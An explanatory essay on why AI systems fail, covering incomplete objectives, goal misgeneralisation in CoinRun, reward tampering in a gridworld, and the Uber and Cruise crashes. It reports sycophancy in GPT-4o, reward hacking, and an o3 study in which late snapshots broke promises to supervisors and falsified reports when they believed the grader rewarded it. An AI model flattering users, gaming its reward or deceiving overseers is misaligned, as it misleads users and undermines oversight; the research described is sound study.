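An objective is wrong if it contains a mistaken term or weight, and incomplete if it leaves out something that matters. Incomplete objectives often cause negative side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) defines these as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. In the paper's main example, a self-driving car that minimises travel time drives through puddles at full speed and splashes pedestrians.

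Suppose full speed takes 10 minutes and splashes four people, while slowing down takes 11 minutes and splashes nobody. The designers would accept a delay of 2 minutes to spare one pedestrian. The car chooses whichever option has the lower cost:

| Objective | Cost of full speed | Cost of slowing down | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended: minutes + 2 per person splashed | 18 | 11 | Slow down |
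| Incomplete: minutes only | 10 | 11 | Full speed |
| Wrong weight: minutes + 0.1 per person splashed | 10.4 | 11 | Full speed |

Leaving out a term is mathematically the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the two faulty objectives can produce identical behaviour. A mistaken term is easier to find than a missing one because engineers can check which outcomes it rewards, as OpenAI did with the Nerdy signal. With a missing term there is nothing to check, so designers may learn of it only when someone complains, such as a pedestrian who got wet.

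The Nerdy reward was a wrong objective because it gave points for something OpenAI did not want. The GPT-4o update had both kinds of fault. The weights were wrong, and the thumbs signal was incomplete because it recorded how users reacted to a response but not what happened to them later. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But users who tried HH also came back more often, so a longer-term measure can still reward flattery.

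Some side effects occur even though the objective is sound. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars were right to avoid hitting obstacles, but their software lacked the information that edging forward would scare the birds away. Engineers solved the problem by adding it. More information of that kind would not help the car at the puddle, which could predict every splash perfectly and still drive through, because its objective has no penalty for splashes.

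### Changing the reward

Greater capability does not fix a wrong objective either. In the flattery table, stronger optimisation helps when the weights are good and hurts when they are bad. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) warns that a more competent agent may discover new ways to exploit an imperfect reward. Better information can also do harm, because a model that knows more about a user's hopes can tailor its flattery to them. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

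The quickest response is to add an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that, for GPT-5.5, OpenAI told Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. PC Gamer called this a band-aid. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins back, which suggests that the instruction did not remove the habit from the network.

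Prompts are still useful while a better fix is under way. OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's instructions within hours. Restoring the earlier version took a day, and training a new model takes far longer. But someone has to recognise the fault before writing an instruction against it, and the model may not always follow it.

A lasting repair requires finding the faulty part of the reward, changing it and training again. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. Without the filtering, the old examples would have taught new models the habit even under a corrected reward.

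Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with the user, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the business-plan example with a thumbs weight of 0.6, the penalty would be 0.08. The two replies would then score the same, and flattery would stay at 20% however strong the optimisation. A larger penalty would bring flattery below the untrained model's level, but too large a penalty would teach the model to disagree with users who are right.

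Changing a reward can also make an agent worse at its main task or introduce new risks, so Saisubramanian and colleagues recommend testing the agent extensively before using it again. For side effects that are unwelcome but not dangerous, they suggest keeping the original objective and letting the agent sacrifice a limited amount of it. If the car may take up to 10% longer than the fastest trip, it can take 11 minutes and splash nobody. A 5% limit allows only 10.5 minutes, so the car will still drive through the puddle at full speed. This method works only if someone has first reported the splashes. Other methods penalise any change to the surroundings, which requires no list of what matters but can discourage changes that people want. Agents can also learn the objective from people instead of relying on what the designers wrote down.

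Retraining may hide a fault instead of removing it. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, the models did better on safety tests but remained almost as manipulative. Filtering out bad conversations with another language model worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The surest way to show that a changed reward has solved the problem is to repeat the training with only that change. OpenAI gave no results from such a test in either account, and it called its explanation of the GPT-4o update an early assessment.

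After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let some volunteers try new versions early, and to block a launch over qualitative concerns even if the metrics looked good. The goblin references appeared about six months later. Sycophancy tests don't measure how often a model mentions creatures, and OpenAI first noticed the pattern through user complaints and one researcher's curiosity. Riedl told Northeastern Global News that companies under pressure to release models have limited capacity to test them, and may discover a habit only months after training began.

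The company's own goals also affect which rewards it chooses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o and that experts considered it safer. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company looks at whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Users had also returned more often to HH, so a company that uses this measure to choose between versions may select for flattery even if it has removed it from the reward.

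## Failures that belong to two parts at once

OpenAI traced its goblins mainly to one reward signal. Some failures are harder to assign to one part, even when researchers know exactly what happened, because either of two repairs would have prevented them or because the parts overlap. The usual examples are two experiments with simple games. In one, an agent ran past the coin it was supposed to collect, and in the other, agents put a bucket over their heads instead of watering tomatoes.

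### A coin that always lay at the end

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for testing how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A program generates the levels, which vary widely, but the character always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right. Hitting an obstacle is fatal, and the only reward is for collecting the coin.

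Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one the reward measured. Langosco and colleagues consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than a less capable one.

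An agent that only runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects is a poor guide to its goal. A replication called *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

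Running right and heading for the end wall also look the same in a normal level. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. Their training method uses two learned parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest beside the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. Apparently the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, but neither had learned to get the coin.

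Small changes to the training levels repaired the failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

With the coin placed randomly in 2% of training levels, an agent that only runs right might pick up 55% of those coins in passing. It would then miss the coin in about 0.9% of all training levels (0.02 × 0.45), so it would earn slightly less than an agent that looks for the coin, and training can act on that difference. With no randomly placed coins, the two agents earn the same reward, however long training lasts. A small difference is not always enough to correct the behavior, though. In a similar experiment with a mouse and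 cheese in a maze, the mouse kept heading for the top right corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region around that corner.

### A learning error or an objective error?

The argument for calling this a learning error is that the reward was right. It gave 10 points for the coin and nothing for the wall, so an agent that ran past the coin scored badly on the reward it was trained on. An agent that fails because its reward is wrong still scores well on that reward, as ChatGPT did when it flattered users. The substitution test supports the same conclusion. If the designers had replaced their reward with a perfect statement of what they wanted, the scores on every training level would have been the same, and so the agent would have learned the same thing.

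One can argue that this was an error in the objective, because the agent never had access to the rule behind the scores. It saw only the scores, on levels where reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same event. An agent that learned to reach the end had learned perfectly from what it was given, so the designers had not fully conveyed their goal. On this view, the objective consists of the reward and the training levels together.

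*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms outer and inner alignment, which are used in much of the debate. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the programmers want, or *R* = *U* in the notation used for the heater. Inner alignment means that the trained model's own objective matches *R*. Their example is an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and the difference shows only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

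"Risks from Learned Optimization" defined inner alignment only for models that search internally through possible plans for one that scores well on some objective. Langosco and colleagues did not show that the CoinRun agent does this. Many people now use "inner" more loosely, for any model that learns the wrong goal from the right reward, and in that sense CoinRun is a standard example of an inner alignment failure.

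*"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* argues that if training finds the best policy for the training environment, any failure of that policy to carry over to the real world is an outer failure. *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes sorting failures by their main cause. A failure is outer if it comes mainly from wrong rewards during training, and inner if it comes mainly from inductive biases, the learning method's tendency to favour some rules over others that fit the training equally well. According to *on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment*, whether a failure is inner or outer depends on how we choose to divide responsibility between the reward and the training process.

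For CoinRun, "learning error" seems the better label, because the designers' rule already covered the new levels and ranked the outcomes correctly. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is harder to classify. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and nothing in the training indicated which they meant, so it is fairer to call the objective incomplete.

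The essay *Pop quiz* shows how unstable judgments about outer and inner failures can be. It describes an AI that learns to write useful changes to computer programs, with human programmers who always judge its work correctly. Once in use, the AI forces people to spend their days approving useless changes. In a group of more than ten alignment researchers, most called this an outer failure. A second version adds that the AI had written useful changes during training only to trick the programmers, and almost everyone called that an inner failure. But the second version only adds a detail to the first, so the first should have been called inner or ambiguous.

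*Pop quiz* suggests using the distinction to plan repairs rather than to sort failures. If the feedback during training was bad, the designers should fix it. If the feedback was good but the model generalised badly, they should vary the training or change the learning method. The researcher Alex Turner objects to the division even as a plan. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarises Turner's essay, which criticises first writing down what we want almost perfectly and then getting an AI to care only about that. Turner thinks each step adds a needless difficulty or assumption.

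### Tomatoes that only look watered

The tomato experiment comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits these environments with language models. The agent moves around a grid and waters tomato plants by stepping on their squares. At each time step, every watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of plants that *look* watered to the agent. One square contains a bucket, and while the agent stands there with the bucket over its head, all the plants look watered.

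Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms for a million steps each. They kept a second score, hidden from the agents, for the plants that really were watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket instead of watering. An unwatered plant has only about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of staying wet throughout a 100-step game, but an agent under the bucket continues to see a healthy garden.

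A sensor that the bucket could not cover would prevent this, and so would a reward based on the hidden score. The policy needs no repair, since it is already the best one for the reward it receives. The heater whose thermometer read 2 degrees low was different because it could not affect its thermometer's error. But a heater that learned from a reward for a thermometer reading of 20 could earn the full reward in a freezing house if it could warm the thermometer without warming the room.

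Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe this mathematically. Let *U*(*s*), a number from 0 to 1, be the true reward in state *s*. The agent receives

*R*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*U*(*s*)),

where *C*ₛ describes what the reward channel does to the true reward in that state. A working channel leaves it unchanged, so *C*ₛ(*x*) = *x*. Under the bucket, *C*ₛ(*x*) = 1 whatever *x* is. The physical fault is in the sensor, which is part of *C*, but the result is that *R* differs from *U*, and this is the definition of an objective error. An agent that maximises *R* will seek out the states where the channel exaggerates most.

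More observations through the same channel do not help. For any *U* and *C*, Everitt and colleagues construct an opposite world in which the true reward is 1 − *U*(*s*) and the channel turns each *x* into *C*ₛ(1 − *x*). The two changes cancel out, so the agent receives exactly the same rewards in both worlds. For example:

| Where the agent stands | Reward it receives | True reward, normal world | True reward, opposite world |
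|---|---|---|---|
| Among the tomatoes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| At the bucket | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the opposite world, the "bucket" is really the switch for a sprinkler that waters every plant, and the view from among the tomatoes is misleading. The agent can't learn which world it is in, however often it visits each place. If it always waters by hand, it loses nothing in the normal world but gets 0.8 less than it could in the opposite one. If it always uses the bucket, these losses are reversed. Its best strategy is to split its time evenly, which loses 0.4 in either world. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if any reward and any corruption are possible, no policy can reduce the worst-case loss to less than half that of the worst policy.

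Limiting the number of states with corrupted rewards is not enough either. Even if at most two of 100 doubtful states have a corrupted reward, an agent can, in the worst case, settle permanently in a state worth 0.01 when another is worth 1. This can happen even if the agent treats the reward it receives only as evidence about the true reward.

Learning about a state from somewhere else does help. While the agent is away from the bucket, a supervisor could tell it what standing under the bucket is worth. If at most *q* states corrupt the agent's information, it can learn a state's true reward by taking a majority vote among reports received in more than 2*q* states. With one corrupt state, reports from three states are enough. As with the voting aircraft sensors, this fails if the reports share a fault, for instance if the supervisor makes the same mistake each time. The agent must also aim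 for the true reward it has inferred, because it will go back to the bucket if it still maximises the raw signal.

Leike and colleagues note that an agent with a correct reward gains by overcoming its weaknesses, while an agent with a faulty reward gains nothing by correcting the fault. If the CoinRun agent continues training on levels with moved coins, it loses points whenever it misses one, which gives it an incentive to change, whereas more training in the tomato garden only reinforces the use of the bucket.

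### Learning to please the grader

Training language models by reinforcement learning creates the same ambiguity as CoinRun. A grader scores the model's answers, often by running automatic tests. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two goals produce the same behaviour, just as seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level did.

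Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. They changed what each snapshot believed about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. For instance, the grader likes single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership likes double ones.
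2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured

grader gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when leadership prefers them.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the second party's. The second party is necessary because a model that learns only that the grader likes single quotes might conclude that users like them too, and use them for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues put the preferences in training documents instead of the prompt because a model may not believe a prompt that states them, or may recognise it as a test.

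The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 coding tests grew between the earliest and latest snapshots. Gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less. The growth was clear on short programming tasks but smaller and less certain on some others.

Højmark and colleagues then replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it could not finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

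| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference to the grader's. The late snapshot therefore mostly lied when it believed that its developers wanted honesty and the grader did not. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

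The method also worked reasonably well on models whose leanings the researchers already knew. On a test with short programming tasks, the average gap was 33 points for an ordinary open model and 86 for a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. For another model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still sided slightly with the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because the training had not fully worked.

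The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. But differences between the documents cannot easily explain why the same documents had so much more effect on the late snapshot.

Moving the coin in CoinRun helped because an agent that ran to the end then lost points, but a similar fix may not work here. Whenever the grader's scores differ from the developers' judgment in training, a model that follows the grader scores higher than one that does what the developers want. If the developers improve the grader until its scores always match their judgment, the two models score the same, and training still doesn't favor the one they want.

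More varied training could make the problem worse. *Physics of RL* describes a simple mathematical model in which greater variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This is plausible because a habit suited to one kind of task earns reward only on that kind, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every task. A toy model cannot show how strong the effect is in real training, but it is a good reason not to assume that variety will fix every misgeneralised goal.

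### Agents without clear parts

A more basic objection is that many agents do not have the parts that the four-way division assumes. The CoinRun agent, like the network that steers a car directly from camera images, is a single network with no perception part to replace. When it ran past the coin, it may have failed to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place, which sounds like a problem of perception, or recognised the coin but had no tendency to go towards it, which sounds like a problem of goals. Either problem would lie in the same network.

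Under the definitions used for the heater, this is a failure of policy, because the observation is the image on the screen, the image was accurate, and everything after it is policy. This classification is consistent, but it puts almost everything of interest about such an agent into one category. To learn more, researchers can change the agent's situation instead of its parts. Langosco and colleagues did this with the wall that the character could walk through, and Højmark and colleagues did it by changing beliefs about the grader. Such tests show what the behaviour depends on, though they may not show why.

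The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can also be unclear. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that traditional theories treat an agent as if it acted on the world from outside. A real agent is embedded in the world it acts on, and its own parts can change. The bucket is a mild example, since one of the agent's actions alters its own sensor.

In another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, one of the agent's actions changes its policy. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a piece of gold and 5 more if it drinks whisky on the way, but drinking makes it move at random most of the time. One learning algorithm drank the whisky because it valued each action as if the agent could follow its best plan afterwards. A version that learned from the moves the agent actually made avoided the whisky. After drinking, the agent's moves no longer match its plan, as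 with an actuator fault, but here the mismatch results from the agent's own earlier choice.

Other agents cause a further difficulty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that an agent's surroundings may contain agents with similar policies, which standard theories of a single learner leave out. Suppose two copies of the feedback heater share a room, and each adds half a unit of heat for every degree below 20. If the room is at 16 degrees, each adds two units, and together they raise the temperature to 24. Both then cut back by two units, the room returns to 16, and the cycle repeats forever. Each heater has a good thermometer, a good valve and the right objective, and alone it would have brought the room to 20.

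One reply to these objections is that the division sorts failures by what would repair them, rather than by where in the agent they occur. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) observes that the line between an agent and its environment is often unclear even in a short program, and that people draw such lines around fairly stable parts to help describe what happens. On this view, a "sensing fault" is a failure that better information would fix, whether or not the agent has a separate sensor. We can repair the two heaters by halving each one's corrections or by switching one off, and it does not matter much which part we blame.

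The reply works well when people agree on the repair. Whether CoinRun's failure was in the learning or in the objective, the remedy was to move the coin in some of the training levels. The reply works less well for reward-seeking, because the diagnosis affects what developers try next. Developers who treat it as a learning error may vary the training, which could strengthen the habit. If they treat it as an objective error, they may improve the grader, which removes the reward for siding against the developers but gives the model no reason to stop following the grader. With no proven repair, Højmark and colleagues want AI companies to check for reward-seeking throughout training.

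## Two driving accidents with several causes

Langosco and colleagues could move the coin and run the game again, but investigators of a road accident have only one event to study. If the car was self-driving, it will have recorded what its sensors detected and what its software did with the data, so investigators can replay parts of the event in simulation. Two accidents in the United States left unusually full records. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a woman whom another car had thrown into its path.

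### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's experimental software was driving a Volvo at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crossing. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

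The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classed each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal of its class, which for a vehicle was usually to follow its lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary.

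Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position does not show which way something is moving, so after most changes the software predicted that the woman would stay where she was. If the class then stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, as a car or cyclist would, although she was walking across the lanes.

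| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
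| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency, but software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds and car plans to slow gradually |
| 0 | 39 | – | Impact |

The car lost a little speed before the emergency only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

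Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. It held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act. If braking as hard as its limits allowed could still prevent the collision, it then did so. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

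### Which changes would have saved her

The sensors had collected enough data about the woman in time to prevent the crash. Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The new version recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The NTSB also found no fault in the brakes, so the failure was in the policy.

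Uber had changed several parts of the software at once, so its simulation does not show which change mattered. The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the effect of some changes. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from the point of collision, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding its own braking limits. A correct prediction of the woman's path at that moment would have been enough for the car to stop in time.

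At 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. If the software had started braking then, the impact speed would have fallen only from 39 mph to between 30 and 35, because the limit on how fast braking could build up was so strict. Uber later made that limit four times higher. With immediate braking and the higher limit, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

| Single change | Likely result |
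|---|---|
| Software keeps recognising her as a pedestrian | Probably no collision, since it could predict a crossing from her movement |
| Software keeps her earlier positions when her class changes | Probably no collision |
| Software expects pedestrians to cross anywhere | Little difference unless it also classes her as a pedestrian |
| Software brakes without the one-second wait | Slower impact |
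| Volvo's own emergency braking stays on | Probably no collision |
| Operator watches the road | Probably no collision |

Volvo simulated its standard emergency braking with 20 versions of the woman's movement. In 17 of them, the braking slowed the car enough that she had passed before it reached her path. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy, and the same car model either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

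Uber had turned this system off whenever its own software was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo to decide which system's command should take priority.

Any one of at least four changes might therefore have saved the woman's life. It is unclear whether the seemingly obvious fix, designing the software to expect people to cross anywhere, would have done so. The NTSB partly attributes the software's failure to label her as a pedestrian to this design gap, but elsewhere treats the two as separate problems. If they were separate, a rule for pedestrians would not have applied to her while the software classed her as a bicycle.

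### The price of a false alarm

Uber held back braking because it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The concern was reasonable, since needless hard braking makes rear-end crashes more likely. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB does not attribute these crashes to false alarms.

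How readily a car should brake depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is real, *F* the cost of braking for nothing and *M* the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard. Braking at once has the lower expected cost if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

If a missed hazard is 500 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever *p*, the probability that the hazard is real, is above about 0.2%. Waiting is worthwhile only if the car learns enough while it waits, or if someone else deals with the real hazards.

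In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 emergency alerts are real, and waiting a second clears up 900 of the 990 false ones. The outcome still depends heavily on the operator, who handles nine of the ten real hazards if attentive and none if distracted.

| Response to an alert | Needless hard stops | Real hazards met too late | Total cost (*F* = 1, *M* = 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at once | 990 | 0 | 990 |
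| Wait, with an attentive operator | 90 | 1 | 590 |
| Wait, with a distracted operator | 90 | 10 | 5,090 |

Waiting is the best choice here if the operator is attentive, but by far the worst if the operator is distracted. Uber's design gave no alert when the wait began, so it did nothing to bring a distracted operator's attention back to the road.

After the crash, Uber removed the wait and allowed hard braking even when this would only soften an impact. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph and had made other improvements to the software, so the report does not show that the wait had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

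The delay is hard to attribute to one source of error. If Uber wanted a car that put far more weight on avoiding a death than on a smooth ride, delaying was a bad policy for that objective. But if the software's limits reflected how Uber actually weighed the two, the objective was at fault. Either way, the fix is to change the rule or make sure that someone is watching.

### The operator and the company

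The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. A phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the operator looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The last glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. An attentive driver leaving the bend before the crash site could have stopped in time by starting to brake within 1.9 seconds.

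The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. But the company played a larger part than this ranking suggests, because people are bad at watching for rare failures and watch less carefully as a system becomes more reliable. Although an ideal operator would probably have prevented the crash, another ordinary operator might also have stopped paying attention.

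This makes the safety of the whole system hard to predict from its parts. Suppose the software makes 100 dangerous mistakes and the operator misses 10% of them, so 10 go uncorrected. If better software makes only 50 but the operator trusts it more and misses 30%, 15 go uncorrected, and the car with its operator is more dangerous than before.

Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person had mainly logged events, but could also have noticed a hazard or a colleague looking at a phone. The company had no dedicated safety manager. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its training prepared operators for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, so Uber knew of a danger that its software did not allow for.

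The investigation shows that the disabled Volvo system, the delayed braking and the missing second person each left more of the car's safety to one operator, though a breakdown by parts lists them separately. Someone reviewing these decisions one at a time could easily have missed the danger, because each was safer if the other protections were still in place.

### A robotaxi pulls over

The San Francisco accident happened on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board. Cruise commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted version together with a law firm's report on the company's conduct. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

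| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi commands its brakes and steering to respond |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

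After a collision, the software chose between keeping the car where it was and pulling it over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly concluded that the woman had hit the side of the car, so it pulled the car over.

This error began with the lidar's poor view of the woman. Just before impact, it could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, according to a passage of Exponent's analysis quoted by The Autopian, a car news site. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. A map error then made the outcome worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over rule would have let it stop, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong.

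The car therefore moved because of two false beliefs, and correcting either might have kept it still. Cruise tested the first correction by updating the collision detection, and reported that a car with the new software would have remained stationary.

More consistent classification would probably have saved the woman in Tempe, but it would not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, where the error that mattered was in Cruise's estimate of the woman's position. Cruise's software also lost track of what kind of object she was, but after a collision it treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

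### Was the pull-over rule reasonable?

Pulling over after a minor scrape clears the road and protects the people in the car, so one view is that the rule was sound and the software mistook the collision for a minor one. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the rule was also at fault because it let the car move off a twentieth of a second after stopping, even though the software had recently detected a pedestrian nearby and then lost track of her. The car didn't wait for remote staff to look at the scene.

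Koopman has the better argument, because dragging a person is far worse than blocking traffic needlessly. A good rule therefore has to account for the chance that the belief behind an action is false. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone is under the car, and that dragging a person is as bad as blocking traffic for 100,000 minutes. The expected harm from moving is then equal to 100 minutes of blocked traffic, so a one-minute wait is easily worthwhile.

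The woman's body made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others. This triggered a fault response that stopped the car, although the software had not recognised her. Without that response, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Her legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

Whether the car should have avoided hitting her at all depends on what we compare it with. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. It also estimated that a reasonable human driver would take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react and then more than a second to stop, and so would probably have hit her. Koopman objects that the analysis switches between comparing the car with an ideal machine and comparing it with an ordinary driver.

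The same problem affects any substitution test. A perfect driver in place of the software would have avoided the first impact, but an ordinary driver probably would not have. The comparison with a human also starts rather late. Several seconds earlier, the car had more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would leave it in time. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's requirement to slow down for people in crossings. The software also predicted that her path might meet the Nissan's, but it checked only for collisions involving the robotaxi.

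The dragging was an error by both standards. Exponent accepts that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Remote staff and a slow correction

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within 5 seconds, but by then it was already pulling over without a decision from them. Fortune (2024) reported that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw.

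Koopman argues that a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging. The Tempe crash shows that a safety driver may not be watching, but even a distracted one would probably notice an impact. Uber's distracted operator braked 0.7 seconds after the collision, and a driver who reacted that quickly in San Francisco would still have had more than a second to prevent the pull-over.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise showed or tried to show regulators the full video but did not point out the dragging. Connection problems disrupted some of the screenings. The law firm blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later.

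The company's response affected how long other people were exposed to the same fault, though it did not cause the woman's injuries. The collision software was in 950 vehicles, and Cruise estimated that it could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. An accident analysis that covers only the car leaves out the people who decide whether to keep the fleet running while they look for the cause.

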